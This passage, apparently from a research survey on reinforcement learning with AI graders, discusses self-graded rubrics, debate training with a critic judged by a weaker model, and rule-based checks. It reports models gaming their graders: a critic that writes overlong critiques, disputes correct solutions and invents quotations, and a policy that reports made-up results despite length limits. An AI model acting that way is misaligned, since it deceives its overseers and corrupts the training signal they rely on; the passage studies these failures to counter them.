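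The paper does not examine self-grading. Repaired rubrics could help any grader, and a frozen self-grader could use them without other changes. But the same model writes the first rubric, attacks it and confirms the defects, so a policy that repaired its own rubrics this way would face the same limits as with other criteria it writes itself.

### Training a critic

Debate provides the grader with objections to the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and, under a different prompt, to critique its own solutions. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder.

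Without a critic, accuracy improved at first, then declined even as the reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers of open-ended tasks have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

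The critic also learned tactics for exploiting the judge. In early trials its critiques grew long and it won on almost every prompt, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. It still learned to dispute correct solutions, although one version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm them. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critique helped in that case.

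Some simpler alternatives failed, including having the judge compare two solutions side by side, which led to faster reward hacking than judging them singly. Moonshot's pairwise grading may carry the same risk, although K2's critic is not weaker than its policy and also trains on tasks with known results.

Debate is the closest of these remedies to self-grading, because the policy criticises its own work. But a different model gives the verdict, and the experiment used neither rubrics nor open-ended tasks. With a rubric, the critic could argue that an answer fails particular criteria, which would target the grader's tendency to credit things that the answer only implies. The critic might equally learn to raise objections that sound convincing but aren't valid.

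### Rule-based checks

A program can check some properties of an answer more reliably than a model can. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will display after a command. Its reinforcement learning combined rubric scores with rule-based rewards. The main results measure the combined effect of three training stages, so they don't isolate the contribution of the rules.

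Rules are the only remedy discussed here that developers have clearly used with self-graders. Moonshot and Meta both imposed length limits. Meta's limit kept the research plans short but did not stop the policy from inventing results, because a program that counts words can't check whether a reported measurement is real.
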